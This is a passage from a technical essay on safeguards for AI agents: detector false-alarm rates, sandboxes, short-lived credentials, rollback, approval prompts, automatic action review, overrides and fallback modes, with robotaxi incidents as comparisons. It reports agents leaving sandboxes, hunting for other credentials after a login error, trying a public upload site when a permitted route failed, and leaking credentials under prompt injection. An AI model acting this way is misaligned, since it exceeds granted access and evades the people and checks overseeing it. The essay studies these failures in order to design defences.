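where π is the share of cases that are unusual, and TPR and FPR are the true and false alarm rates. Suppose one step in 1,000 is unusual, and a detector catches 95% of unusual steps and misfires on 5% of normal ones. Out of 100,000 steps, 100 are unusual and it catches 95 of them. It also misfires on 4,995 of the 99,900 normal steps. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are right, or about 2%. In a run of 200 normal steps, it raises ten false alarms on average.

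The formula gives a fairer comparison of the agent detectors. The last column below assumes that one run in 100 is bad.

| Detector | Bad runs caught | Good runs flagged | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 91% | about 5% | about 16% |
| Distance in activations (Naagarajan and Streif) | about 63% | 10% | 6% |
| Tool use (Abbasi and colleagues) | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| Sequence of calls (Abbasi and colleagues) | 68% | 4.5% | 13% |
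| Action monitor with Llama | 90% | 17% | 5% |
| Action monitor with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88% | 4% | 19% |

The tests differed between detectors, so the order is only a rough guide, but in every row at least four out of five alarms would be false. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review rather than replace that review.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also catches fewer unlisted states. If a normal run has 200 steps and the company wants a false alarm in only one such run out of 20, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.025% per step. Setting a threshold for that rate by ranking would take at least 3,999 stored steps, or about 20 full trial runs. Steps within a run resemble one another, so it would be wise to collect more.

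The company can decide how to respond to an alarm by comparing costs, as it does for a broken safeguard. If 2% of alarms are right and one unusual step in ten would do damage, an alarm means a 0.2% chance of damage. A wrongly deleted batch costs $20,000, as before, so the expected loss is $40 and it is worth spending $2 to hold the deletion. For a write that costs $100 to repair, the expected loss is only 20 cents, so the software should log the alarm and continue.

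Few of these alarms should go straight to the approver, who would have to read about 50 to find one unusual step and might soon stop reading them carefully. A second check can filter them first. If it also catches 95% of unusual steps but wrongly flags only one normal step in 1,000, as a check that counts records might, then about 95% of the steps flagged by both checks are unusual. This assumes the two checks make their mistakes independently.

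The false alarm rate can also jump during a transition, as it did when Abbasi and colleagues hid the tool names. If alarms rise from one step in 20 to most steps, the company should treat them as one event, because something has changed in the agent, its tools or the detector. It would make sense to pause deletions and find out which of them changed, without asking a person to review every alarm.

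## Sandboxes, permissions and approvals

Any detector will miss some changes in conditions, so a deployment also needs limits that apply even when no one has noticed a change. These limits can be hard, such as a sandbox without internet access, or soft, such as a prompt for a person to approve an action. As with AgentSpec's rules, the user may still be able to lift a limit that the agent cannot exceed.

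### Limits that work without detection

| Hard limit | Harm it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Changes to files outside the agent's folder | Damage inside the folder |
| Container or virtual machine | Damage to the computer that runs the agent | Misuse of any folder or service that people connect to it |
| Network allowlist | Contact with unlisted sites | Sending data to the wrong account on a listed site |
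| Short-lived credential | Use of old access after it expires | Any permitted action before then |
| Spending cap | The total bill | Wasting the whole allowance |
| Transaction with rollback | Lasting damage from changes the software can still discard | E-mails, payments and other effects outside the system |

An operating-system sandbox restricts a program and everything that program starts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the sandbox allows the agent to read files and to write inside its working folder, but blocks network access by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why both file and network access need limits. A hijacked agent could send out private keys if its network access were unrestricted, or use unrestricted file access to escape the sandbox and reach the network. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also starts with network access off, according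 to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

A container gives an agent its own files and processes but usually shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host computer. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which adds another barrier, and small versions called microVMs start quickly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can access only the folders the user selects, and one setting lets the agent write to a folder but not delete from it. The migration company could similarly deny delete rights to the agent's ordinary database account.

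Isolation can make an agent less reliable and harder to monitor. Cowork's first version ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so a start-up failure left the user with nothing that worked. Anthropic then moved the part that directs the agent outside and kept code execution inside. The virtual machine also kept out companies' security monitoring software, so strong isolation can hide a change that a monitor should detect. Anthropic has seen its models leave a sandbox to finish a task, and in 2026 agents under test reached live systems, so operators need to verify that the isolation works.

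Network allowlists can permit more than intended. Cowork's list had to include Anthropic's own service, and an outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a user's file could make the agent upload other files to an attacker's account there. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. The company concludes that allowing a site means allowing everything an agent can do there.

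Short-lived credentials limit how long a mistake about access can last. Cowork's agent gets a token for one session, and cancelling that token does not affect the user's login. How long a credential should last depends on how fast the agent works. If the remover could delete two batches a minute, a ten-minute credential would allow up to 20 deletions after conditions had changed. Those deletions could cost $400,000, at $20,000 for each wrongly deleted batch. A credential that works once, for one named batch, would limit the loss to $20,000.

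Spending caps and other limits on totals catch harm that builds up from permitted actions. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps restarting a service it is allowed to restart, until nobody can use it. The software described in the paper can limit both a single action, such as $200 per transfer, and the total over a run. If the meter works, the migration's $300 cap guarantees that a retry loop will cost no more than $300, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the records the agent copies.

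### What rollback can undo

A database transaction can undo changes to one database, but an agent may also edit files, call other services and send messages. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, extend the idea to a whole task:

1. The agent works on a separate copy of the data, and the software holds outgoing messages and requests in a queue.
2. The software checks the task as a whole, including which earlier results led to each pending action.
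3. It then either applies the changes and releases the queue, or discards both.

In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while the researchers' adaptations of existing defences stopped 14. Those adaptations may have been weaker than the real products, but another plausible reason for the gap is that checking one call at a time cannot reveal that a harmless-looking message contains a password the agent read five steps earlier.

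Once the queue has released a message or payment, Cordon cannot take it back, and restoring an earlier state can cause the agent to send it again. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that pays a bill and then crashes. The software restores it to a point before the payment, so the agent pays again with a new reference number, and the bank treats this as a separate payment. In a survey of 12 agent frameworks, none ensured that each tool call took effect exactly once. The remedy is to log everything that has already gone out and keep that log outside the restored state.

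Some systems prepare a second action to cancel the first, such as a refund for a payment. *POLAR* (2026) cites SagaLLM, which plans these compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure. This works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds, a condition that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also notes for another such system. For example, no later action can fully undo sending a customer list to a stranger.

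The migration company can make its most dangerous action reversible. The remover could move each batch to an archive that the agent cannot change, and keep it there for 30 days, instead of deleting it immediately. A wrong removal would then cost perhaps $100 to repair instead of $20,000. Unlike the PocketOS backups, the archive must be in a different storage volume from the database. The company must also eventually delete the archived data, since it may have no right to keep it.

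### Permitted actions taken for a wrong reason

None of these limits tests whether the agent has a good reason for what it does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but sending the report would give the auditor the raw invoices, which the user had forbidden.

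Even without an attacker, a stale checker report could also lead the migration agent to request a wrong removal that its credential, budget and sandbox all allow. Hard limits would keep the loss to one batch. Soft limits are meant to prevent the wrong removal by having a person or program judge the action in context.

### Approval prompts

The usual soft limit is a prompt that asks the user to approve an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, compared with 93% in Anthropic's reports from earlier that year. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But when the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

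Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer with live data. Even so, the decline matters for the migration, where 150 of the 200 removal requests would come after the fiftieth. The company could instead ask for 20 decisions, each covering ten batches, though a bad batch would be harder to spot among nine good ones.

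Expertise does not stop users from approving agent actions without a close look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, perhaps because they used agents more. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of these cases the users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave them too little information to judge the action.

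Better prompts help, but they take longer to read. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions with four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
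| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but with only 20 people per prompt, the difference could be due to chance. At these speeds, 200 removal requests would take the approver 54 minutes with the shortest prompt and 111 minutes with the last one. The extra hour is worth spending if it prevents even one $20,000 mistake. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can recover from the action, which would help the approver decide which requests to read closely.

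### Fewer prompts and automatic review

A sandbox reduces prompts because people do not need to approve actions that cannot reach anything important. Anthropic reports that sandboxing Claude Code cut prompts by 84%. A second model can then review most of the remaining actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. A reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Overall, sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual prompts.

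Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In the test with the dangerous commands, it blocked 89% of them, however long the session had lasted. It blocked 800 commands that the human testers approved, while the humans blocked six that it allowed. Anthropic sells the product it was testing, but this difference is too large to dismiss. There is also weaker evidence from real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

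Planted commands are also easier to judge than an agent's own misguided attempts to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of similar cases, but those were synthetic.

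That earlier version had another gap. Its reviewing model saw the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This kept the agent, or text hidden in a file, from persuading it to approve a bad action, but such a reviewer also could not see an old date on the checker's report. Anthropic later gave auto mode some facts directly, such as whether a folder contains unsaved work when a command could discard it. The migration company would have to supply the age of the checker's data in the same way. Both laboratories warn that automatic review is not a guarantee, and Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems.

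Warnings are softer still. As well as its hard limits, RATION counts tool calls and tokens and compares them with those of similar harmless tasks. If the agent goes above the 95th percentile, the software holds the next call and asks the agent to reconsider. It then raises the threshold by half, so after k warnings an initial threshold T becomes

T × 1.5ᵏ.

A threshold of 100 calls would rise to about 760 after five warnings. This increase suits a long but harmless job. But an agent stuck in a retry loop would trigger warnings less often as the loop continued, so the company should also keep its spending cap.

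### Who corresponds to the pilot

The aviation case for overrides assumes that whoever lifts a limit knows something the limit does not take into account, supports the limit's purpose and has time to judge. An airline captain both controls the aircraft and is responsible for the flight. In an agent deployment, the agent chooses each action, while the human operator has the authority and responsibility. The argument therefore needs to be tested for the agent and the operator separately.

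An agent often has information that a fixed rule doesn't account for. If a rule requires 1,000 records in every batch, the agent may have read that two customers closed their accounts that morning, so 998 is correct. But it learns almost everything through its tools. If one checker is stale, the agent may have nothing to compare it with, unlike a pilot with a faulty airspeed reading, who can compare other instruments. Agents also guess. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it might have belonged to someone else. A human operator may know things that no tool reports, such as that the company sold a subsidiary last week, but this helps only if the request includes enough detail for the operator to make the connection.

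Pilots have a strong personal reason to share the aim of a flight limit, because they are on board. By contrast, Trębacz and colleagues point out that a coding agent optimised to finish its task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked it. Hidden instructions can also make an agent pursue an attacker's aim instead of the user's.

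Human operators normally support a limit's purpose, but attackers can deceive them too. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The agent sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. An approval prompt would have been weak protection, because the employee believed the task was legitimate. Blocking access to the network or the credentials file would have worked regardless of what anyone believed.

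People overseeing AI agents usually have more time to decide than pilots do. A pilot may have five seconds before hitting the ground, but a change to a customer record can usually wait until morning. If an action can wait, the agent can ask for approval, so it does not need the power to override anything. The human operator therefore fits the pilot's role better than the agent does, provided that requests are few and clear enough to read, because the operator's main shortage is attention.

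### Whether an agent should be able to exceed a limit

The case for letting an agent exceed a limit is strongest when waiting does damage and nobody is available. Suppose that at 3 a.m. a fault makes the writer overwrite good records whose originals are no longer in the old database or its archive. The agent notices, but only an administrator can disable the writer's account, and the administrator is asleep. A hard limit would stop the agent from disabling the account while customers' data was being lost. Limits without exceptions can also lead people to remove them altogether. Trębacz and colleagues observed users switching to a mode without a sandbox to escape constant prompts, and Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

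Whether an exception is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is right to want one. Let q be the probability that it is right, B the benefit of the exception if so, and L the loss if not. Allowing the exception pays on average if

q > L / (B + L).

If spending $5 over the cap would finish a half-copied batch and save a $100 repair, the extra spending breaks even when the agent is right about 5% of the time. Permanently deleting a batch without approval might save $2 of waiting but lose $20,000 if the agent is wrong, so the agent would need to be right 99.99% of the time to break even. A company could therefore give the agent a small reserve for finishing batches but no way around the limit on deletions.

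Letting an agent override its permissions is risky because the agent is most likely to want an exception when something has gone wrong, which is also when its information is least reliable. An attacker who controls the agent can also use any override available to it. Many deployments run the same model, so the same misjudgement may occur in all of them, whereas a pilot's error affects one aircraft. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, add that people use exceptional powers sparingly partly because they fear an audit, and agents have no such fear.

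The company can also prepare for many emergencies without an override. For example, it could give the agent a tool that pauses the writer, which would solve the 3 a.m. problem and which anyone could reverse. Rogers's argument about aircraft still applies to emergencies that nobody foresaw. These should be rare in a migration, since stopping is usually safe. An agent that controls a physical process might not be able to stop safely.

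The middle position is to let only people override a restriction. In auto mode, this applies to actions that the reviewing model should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. To run one, the user has to leave auto mode or enter the command personally. OpenAI (2026) reports that in its own deployment of Codex, administrators can also set requirements that users cannot lift. The agent may ask for an exception, which the user can grant in some cases and only an administrator can grant in others.

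An override should permit only what the reason for it requires. In Codex, a user can approve one action or every action of that type for the rest of the session. The second choice is convenient, but a user may make it while the tools are working, and it still applies if they later fail. For the migration, each override should name the batch, expire after a few minutes and work only once. The record of its use must survive a rollback, or the override could be used again. ACRFence cites a case in which single-use access tokens became available again after a restore.

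### Permissions that depend on conditions

Permissions can also tighten automatically as conditions worsen. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), the software shows the agent a risky tool only while the current state includes the required authorisation. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, states more generally that an action's risk, including how hard the action is to reverse, must stay within the current level of trust in the system. Progent, a system described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, narrows an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them. This difference makes sense because data may be lost if a permission is wrongly widened, whereas wrongly narrowing one usually just causes delay.

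Parkinson and colleagues propose making extra permissions more expensive as they become more dangerous. Their agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, up to a maximum set by its owner. Borrowing uses up a budget, at a rate that includes the multiplier

s = 1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent already has. One such combination is reading untrusted text, reading sensitive data and being able to change or send something. With one of the three, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The software refuses the third at any price. It also keeps counting a permission after the agent has given it back, because the agent may still have the data in its context.

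Nobody has tested this proposal yet, but it points to a weakness in the migration. The agent has all three properties because it reads notes written by customers, handles personal data and writes to a database. The company could avoid this combination by having ordinary code copy the records and showing the agent only counts, error messages and batch numbers.

The table below sets permissions for the migration agent as it stands. Software outside the agent would apply them by issuing or withholding credentials.

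| Condition | Reading | Writing | Removing | What restores full permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the trials | Yes | Yes | One approved batch per credential | |
| Checker slow, but its data current | Yes | Smaller batches, if the trials covered them | No | Three prompt answers in a row |
| Checker down or its data out of date | Yes | Three more batches, marked as unchecked | No | The checker works again and passes those batches |
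| Approver offline | Yes | Yes | No | The approver answers a new request |
| Less than $40 left | Current batch only | Current batch only | No | A person adds money |
| Model or instructions changed | Yes | No | No | New trials, or a return to the tested version |
| Account has gained extra rights | No | No | No | An administrator issues a narrower account |

When several conditions worsen at once, the agent should keep only the permissions that every applicable row allows. If A_i is the set of actions that condition i allows, the permitted set is

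A = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ A₆.

With the approver offline and the checker out of date, the agent could write three more batches but could not remove anything. If the software cannot determine a condition, it should apply the strictest row for that condition. Credentials that expire every few minutes make this the default, because a broken permission service stops renewing them.

An agent may mistake a withdrawn permission for a fault. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error and began searching files for other access tokens, as the PocketOS agent did. The refusal message should therefore give the reason, such as "removal paused, checker data out of date", and the agent should not be able to reach any other credentials. Like other safeguards on writing, tighter write permissions should normally take effect between batches.

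The table works only for changes that the software detects. If the checker's old data carry a new time stamp, the first row still applies, and the approver may sign off on a removal that looks routine. The one-batch credential and the 30-day archive would still limit the damage to one batch, which the company can restore, until someone approves the next batch.

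## Fallback behaviour and handing control to people

Withdrawing an agent's permissions prevents new damage but leaves work unfinished. Once a system has left its validated envelope, it needs a fallback that brings the work to a point where it can wait, and often a person who can take over.

### Safe states and minimal risk conditions

A safe state is one in which a system can remain without causing unacceptable harm until someone resolves the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failed train that comes to a halt. This failure makes the passengers late but is safe, unlike a crash.

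The usual term for a self-driving car's fallback state is "minimal risk condition". The engineering body SAE defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk need not actually be minimal. A car stopped in front of a fire station, for example, may be stable but block fire engines.

An aeroplane cannot stop in flight. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that it can fly in a safe circle instead, and that a spacecraft can settle into a safe orbit. The circle is safe only while the fuel lasts. Ground vehicles can also run out of energy while they wait. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that driverless taxis idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic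 for hours. A safe state therefore needs a time limit and a plan for what happens when it expires.

Stopping the migration halfway can leave two conflicting databases. Suppose 20,000 customer records exist in both, and staff edit 0.5% of them each day, some in the old database and some in the new one. After a week, up to 700 customers have records that differ. If one employee corrected a customer's address in the old database and another corrected the phone number in the new one, neither record is fully correct, and keeping only the newer one would lose a correction. The migration is in a safe state only if, for each batch of records, one copy accepts edits and the other is locked.

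### The Simplex architecture

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described Simplex, a design that pairs a capable component that nobody can fully verify with a simpler one that engineers can verify. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, explains that the combined system keeps the safety of the simple component and gains the features of the complex one.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list:

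1. A fast but unverified program sorts the list. Verified software lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or remove any.
2. The verified software checks that the result is in order, and a timer limits how long the fast program can take.
3. If the result is late or wrong, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead.

The final list is always correct, however badly the fast program behaves. But this relies on an easy check of the answer. When a computer steers an aircraft, there may be no way to tell whether a particular command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. A Simplex system works as follows:

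1. The capable, untrusted controller proposes an action.
2. A switch predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. If the trusted controller could recover from that state, the action goes ahead, even if it is a poor choice.
4. If not, or if the switch cannot tell, the trusted controller takes over.

Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region where the secondary controller can keep it stable.

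Engineers still have to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switch, that the simple part runs in time, and that it works despite the faults they expect. The first requirement rules out a recovery script that the migration agent can edit, and the second rules out one that has to wait because it shares the agent's exhausted rate limit.

### Switching while recovery is possible

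Simplex is one form of run-time assurance, in which software monitors a system during operation and steps in to keep it safe. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no rule at the moment from states in which the system can keep to the rules from then on. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no controller can save it. If the car is travelling at speed v, can brake at a rate a and takes a time τ to react, the switch must act while the distance to the wall is at least

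d = vτ + v²/(2a).

At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 10 + 25 = 35 metres. A switch that waits until only 30 metres remain will fail even if the brakes work perfectly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a safe switching rule depends on how designers describe the region from which the trusted controller can recover. If they make the region too small, the switch interrupts harmless work, and if too large, it acts too late.

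The F-16's automatic ground-avoidance system shows how late a fallback can take over and still work. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This is its only manoeuvre, and it continually predicts the path the manoeuvre would follow and starts it when that path, with a safety margin, would meet the terrain.

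The designers wanted the system to act later than an alert pilot would. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment and judged that pilots would not find later interventions a nuisance. One pilot said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

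For an agent, the last possible moment often comes just before an irreversible action or the last affordable one. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies run-time assurance to a car's high-level commands, and asks whether each would leave enough of the budget to complete the mission. The migration company could let the agent start a batch only if

M ≥ c + f,

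where M is the money left, c the most the batch could cost and f the cost of the fallback. If c is $4 and f is $3, the agent needs $7. With $5 left it has broken no spending limit, but it may be unable to clean up after a failed batch. The $40 threshold from the trials is stricter and leaves ample money for the fallback.

### Fallbacks for agents

Published tests of Simplex designs with language-model agents seem scarce, but the approach suits tasks that ordinary code can bring to an orderly stop.

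| Fallback | Trusted part | When it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A script that finishes or undoes the current batch and suspends the agent's credentials | Customers or staff keep changing the data |
| Read-only mode | Database permissions | Someone acts on the agent's reports, and the reader is returning wrong data |
| Rollback | A transaction, or a restore script that the company has tested | Staff have made valid edits since the restore point |

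Rollback needs the most care. If the company restored the new database to Monday's version, it would lose every correction staff made on Tuesday. For records no longer in the old database, no other copy of those corrections would exist.

A script could also copy every batch with a normal layout, so the company would have a trusted controller for much of the job itself. The script would be less flexible than the agent, just as Sha's verified sorting program is slower than the unverified one. The company would need the agent mainly for unusual records.

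Some tasks have no trusted simple controller. If an agent is settling a payment dispute, a script can stop it from sending messages but cannot continue the conversation, and the customer may miss a deadline while waiting. Handing the work to a second language model does not solve this, because nobody can verify that one either. Foo says in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, that the key to reliability is having a simple, reliable core, not the degree of diversity.

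Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) partly relax this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proving that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The migration agent could likewise propose its own repair for a damaged batch, provided trusted code tested the repair on a copy first. But the method depends on a precise test of safety. Software can calculate the distance between two aircraft, but it has no comparable formula for whether a message will make a dispute worse, so the fallback in such cases has to be a person.

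### The Cruise car that moved after a collision

A fallback can cause harm if the system misreads its situation. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation by its lawyers together with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. According to Exponent, two wrong readings led to the second movement:

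- The pedestrian was mostly hidden from the car's laser sensors just before impact. The software concluded that she was at the car's side, and its response to a side collision was to pull over. For a frontal collision it would have made an emergency stop.
- The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was meant to stop. But its map had the edge of that lane wrongly labelled, so the software rejected the position.

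Exponent found no hardware or software fault that had contributed to the accident. Cruise had five levels of degraded state, ranked by how well a car could still drive. At the mildest level the car finished its shift, and at the most severe it stopped quickly in its lane. Just before the accident, the car was in none of them. The levels described the condition of the car's equipment and did not cover a car whose equipment worked but which had misinterpreted its surroundings. The migration agent would be in a similar position if all its tools worked but its notes wrongly recorded batch 118 as complete.

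A degraded state eventually stopped the car, after the pedestrian's body caused a mismatch between the wheel speeds. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

The car was still for only a twentieth of a second before it moved again. Remote staff received video and sound within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote help after a collision. This rule would be wrong on a railway crossing, but it needs little information. The software already treated any unidentified object it hit as a possible person, so it could have waited without working out which side of the car the woman was on. Koopman suggests that public criticism of driverless taxis for blocking streets may have influenced the decision to make the car move.

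### The Waymo cars that waited

Waymo's driverless taxis caused trouble in the same city by staying still. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to cross. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the staff advise the car but do not take control of it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

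Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator a fuller account. Signals began failing around noon, and the cars coped for several hours. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion. In over 96% of cases, the car later drove on by itself.

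*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the county's transport authority (SFCTA), refers to more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, which fits Waymo's percentage, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

Waiting for confirmation was cautious for each car, but the cars all needed help at the same time and for the same reason. This fallback relied on remote staff. Waymo had introduced it during its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages, but the company had outgrown those conditions. Waymo declined to tell city officials how many remote operators it had for each car. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) cites Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who argued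 that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance.

Average demand is a poor guide to how many people a company needs. Suppose it runs 100 agents, each of which needs six minutes of a person's time once a day. The total is ten hours a day, so if the requests are spread evenly, one person on duty at all times is busy for less than half the time. If a shared database fails, all 100 may ask at once. With N requests that each take s minutes and k people to answer them, the last one is finished after

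W = Ns / k,

or ten hours with one person and five with two.

Waymo responded by reducing the number of separate requests. Sudden increases now trigger an internal alert, and the company can mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars context they would otherwise have to request. The migration company could similarly group alarms by cause, so that one person can make a single decision covering all the affected agents. A mistake would then affect all of them, so the decision should be easy to reverse, as a pause on removals would be.

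A company can also reduce or pause its service before conditions deteriorate. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo had tracked an approaching storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at around 11 a.m. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere. Reducing the fleet early limits how many cars can need help at once, but the company must still be able to help the cars that remain on the road.

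### Handing control to a person

A handover changes who is supervising the job, so it is a transition in its own right and can fail like any other. The fallback has to last until the person is actually in control:

T_fallback > T_notice + T_understand + T_act.

If the approver needs 15 minutes to notice a request, 10 to understand it and 5 to act, the migration must be able to wait at least 30 minutes. If the approver is asleep, it may have to wait eight hours. The crew of Air France 447 had no such waiting period, because the autopilot disconnected as soon as the fault appeared.

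The people involved can also fail to pass information to one another. According to interview notes in Cruise's report, one remote operator had seen the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet, and another had seen the car already pulling over. The incident team still first classified the accident as a minor collision. The first company-wide message that the car had moved with her underneath came at 3:45 a.m., over six hours after the accident. Koopman recommends that companies script these handovers, specify what information to pass on, and keep a log.

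The person needs to know what has happened, what remains uncertain, what is still running and how long they have to decide. If the writer failed during batch 118, for example, the software could send this:

```
MODE: HOLD since 14:32. Nobody has accepted control yet.

KNOWN: The writer failed after 600 of 1,000 records in batch 118.
       The recovery script removed the partial copy.
UNKNOWN: Why the writer failed.

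The live copies of batches 1-100 are only in the new database. Batches 101-117 are in both databases, and any edits should be made to the old copies. Batches 118-200 are only in the old database.

STILL RUNNING: Nothing. The removal of batch 101 is cancelled.

DECIDE BY 18:00: Repair the writer, or extend the pause overnight.
Accept control before changing any records.
```

Ordinary code should write this message from the logs. The agent could add a possible explanation, clearly labelled as unconfirmed.

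The last line of the message is meant to prevent mode confusion, in which a person believes a system is in one mode when it is in another. For example, the approver might think the agent has paused and correct a record by hand, but the writer is still finishing its batch and overwrites the correction. To prevent this, the display should get the current mode from the credentials in force, and the database should let only the agent or the person write at any one time.

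The F-16 system's requirements cover a similar problem. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system must notify the pilot when an automatic recovery starts, when it ends, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly for a recovery to work. The last notice is easy to overlook because nothing has gone wrong yet. An approver likewise needs to know that the checker is unavailable before deciding how carefully to read a request.

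### Four modes for the migration agent

The company can group the permissions described earlier into four modes and enforce them through credentials, as before. If conditions require different modes, the lowest of those modes in the table applies.

| Mode | What can happen | When it starts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
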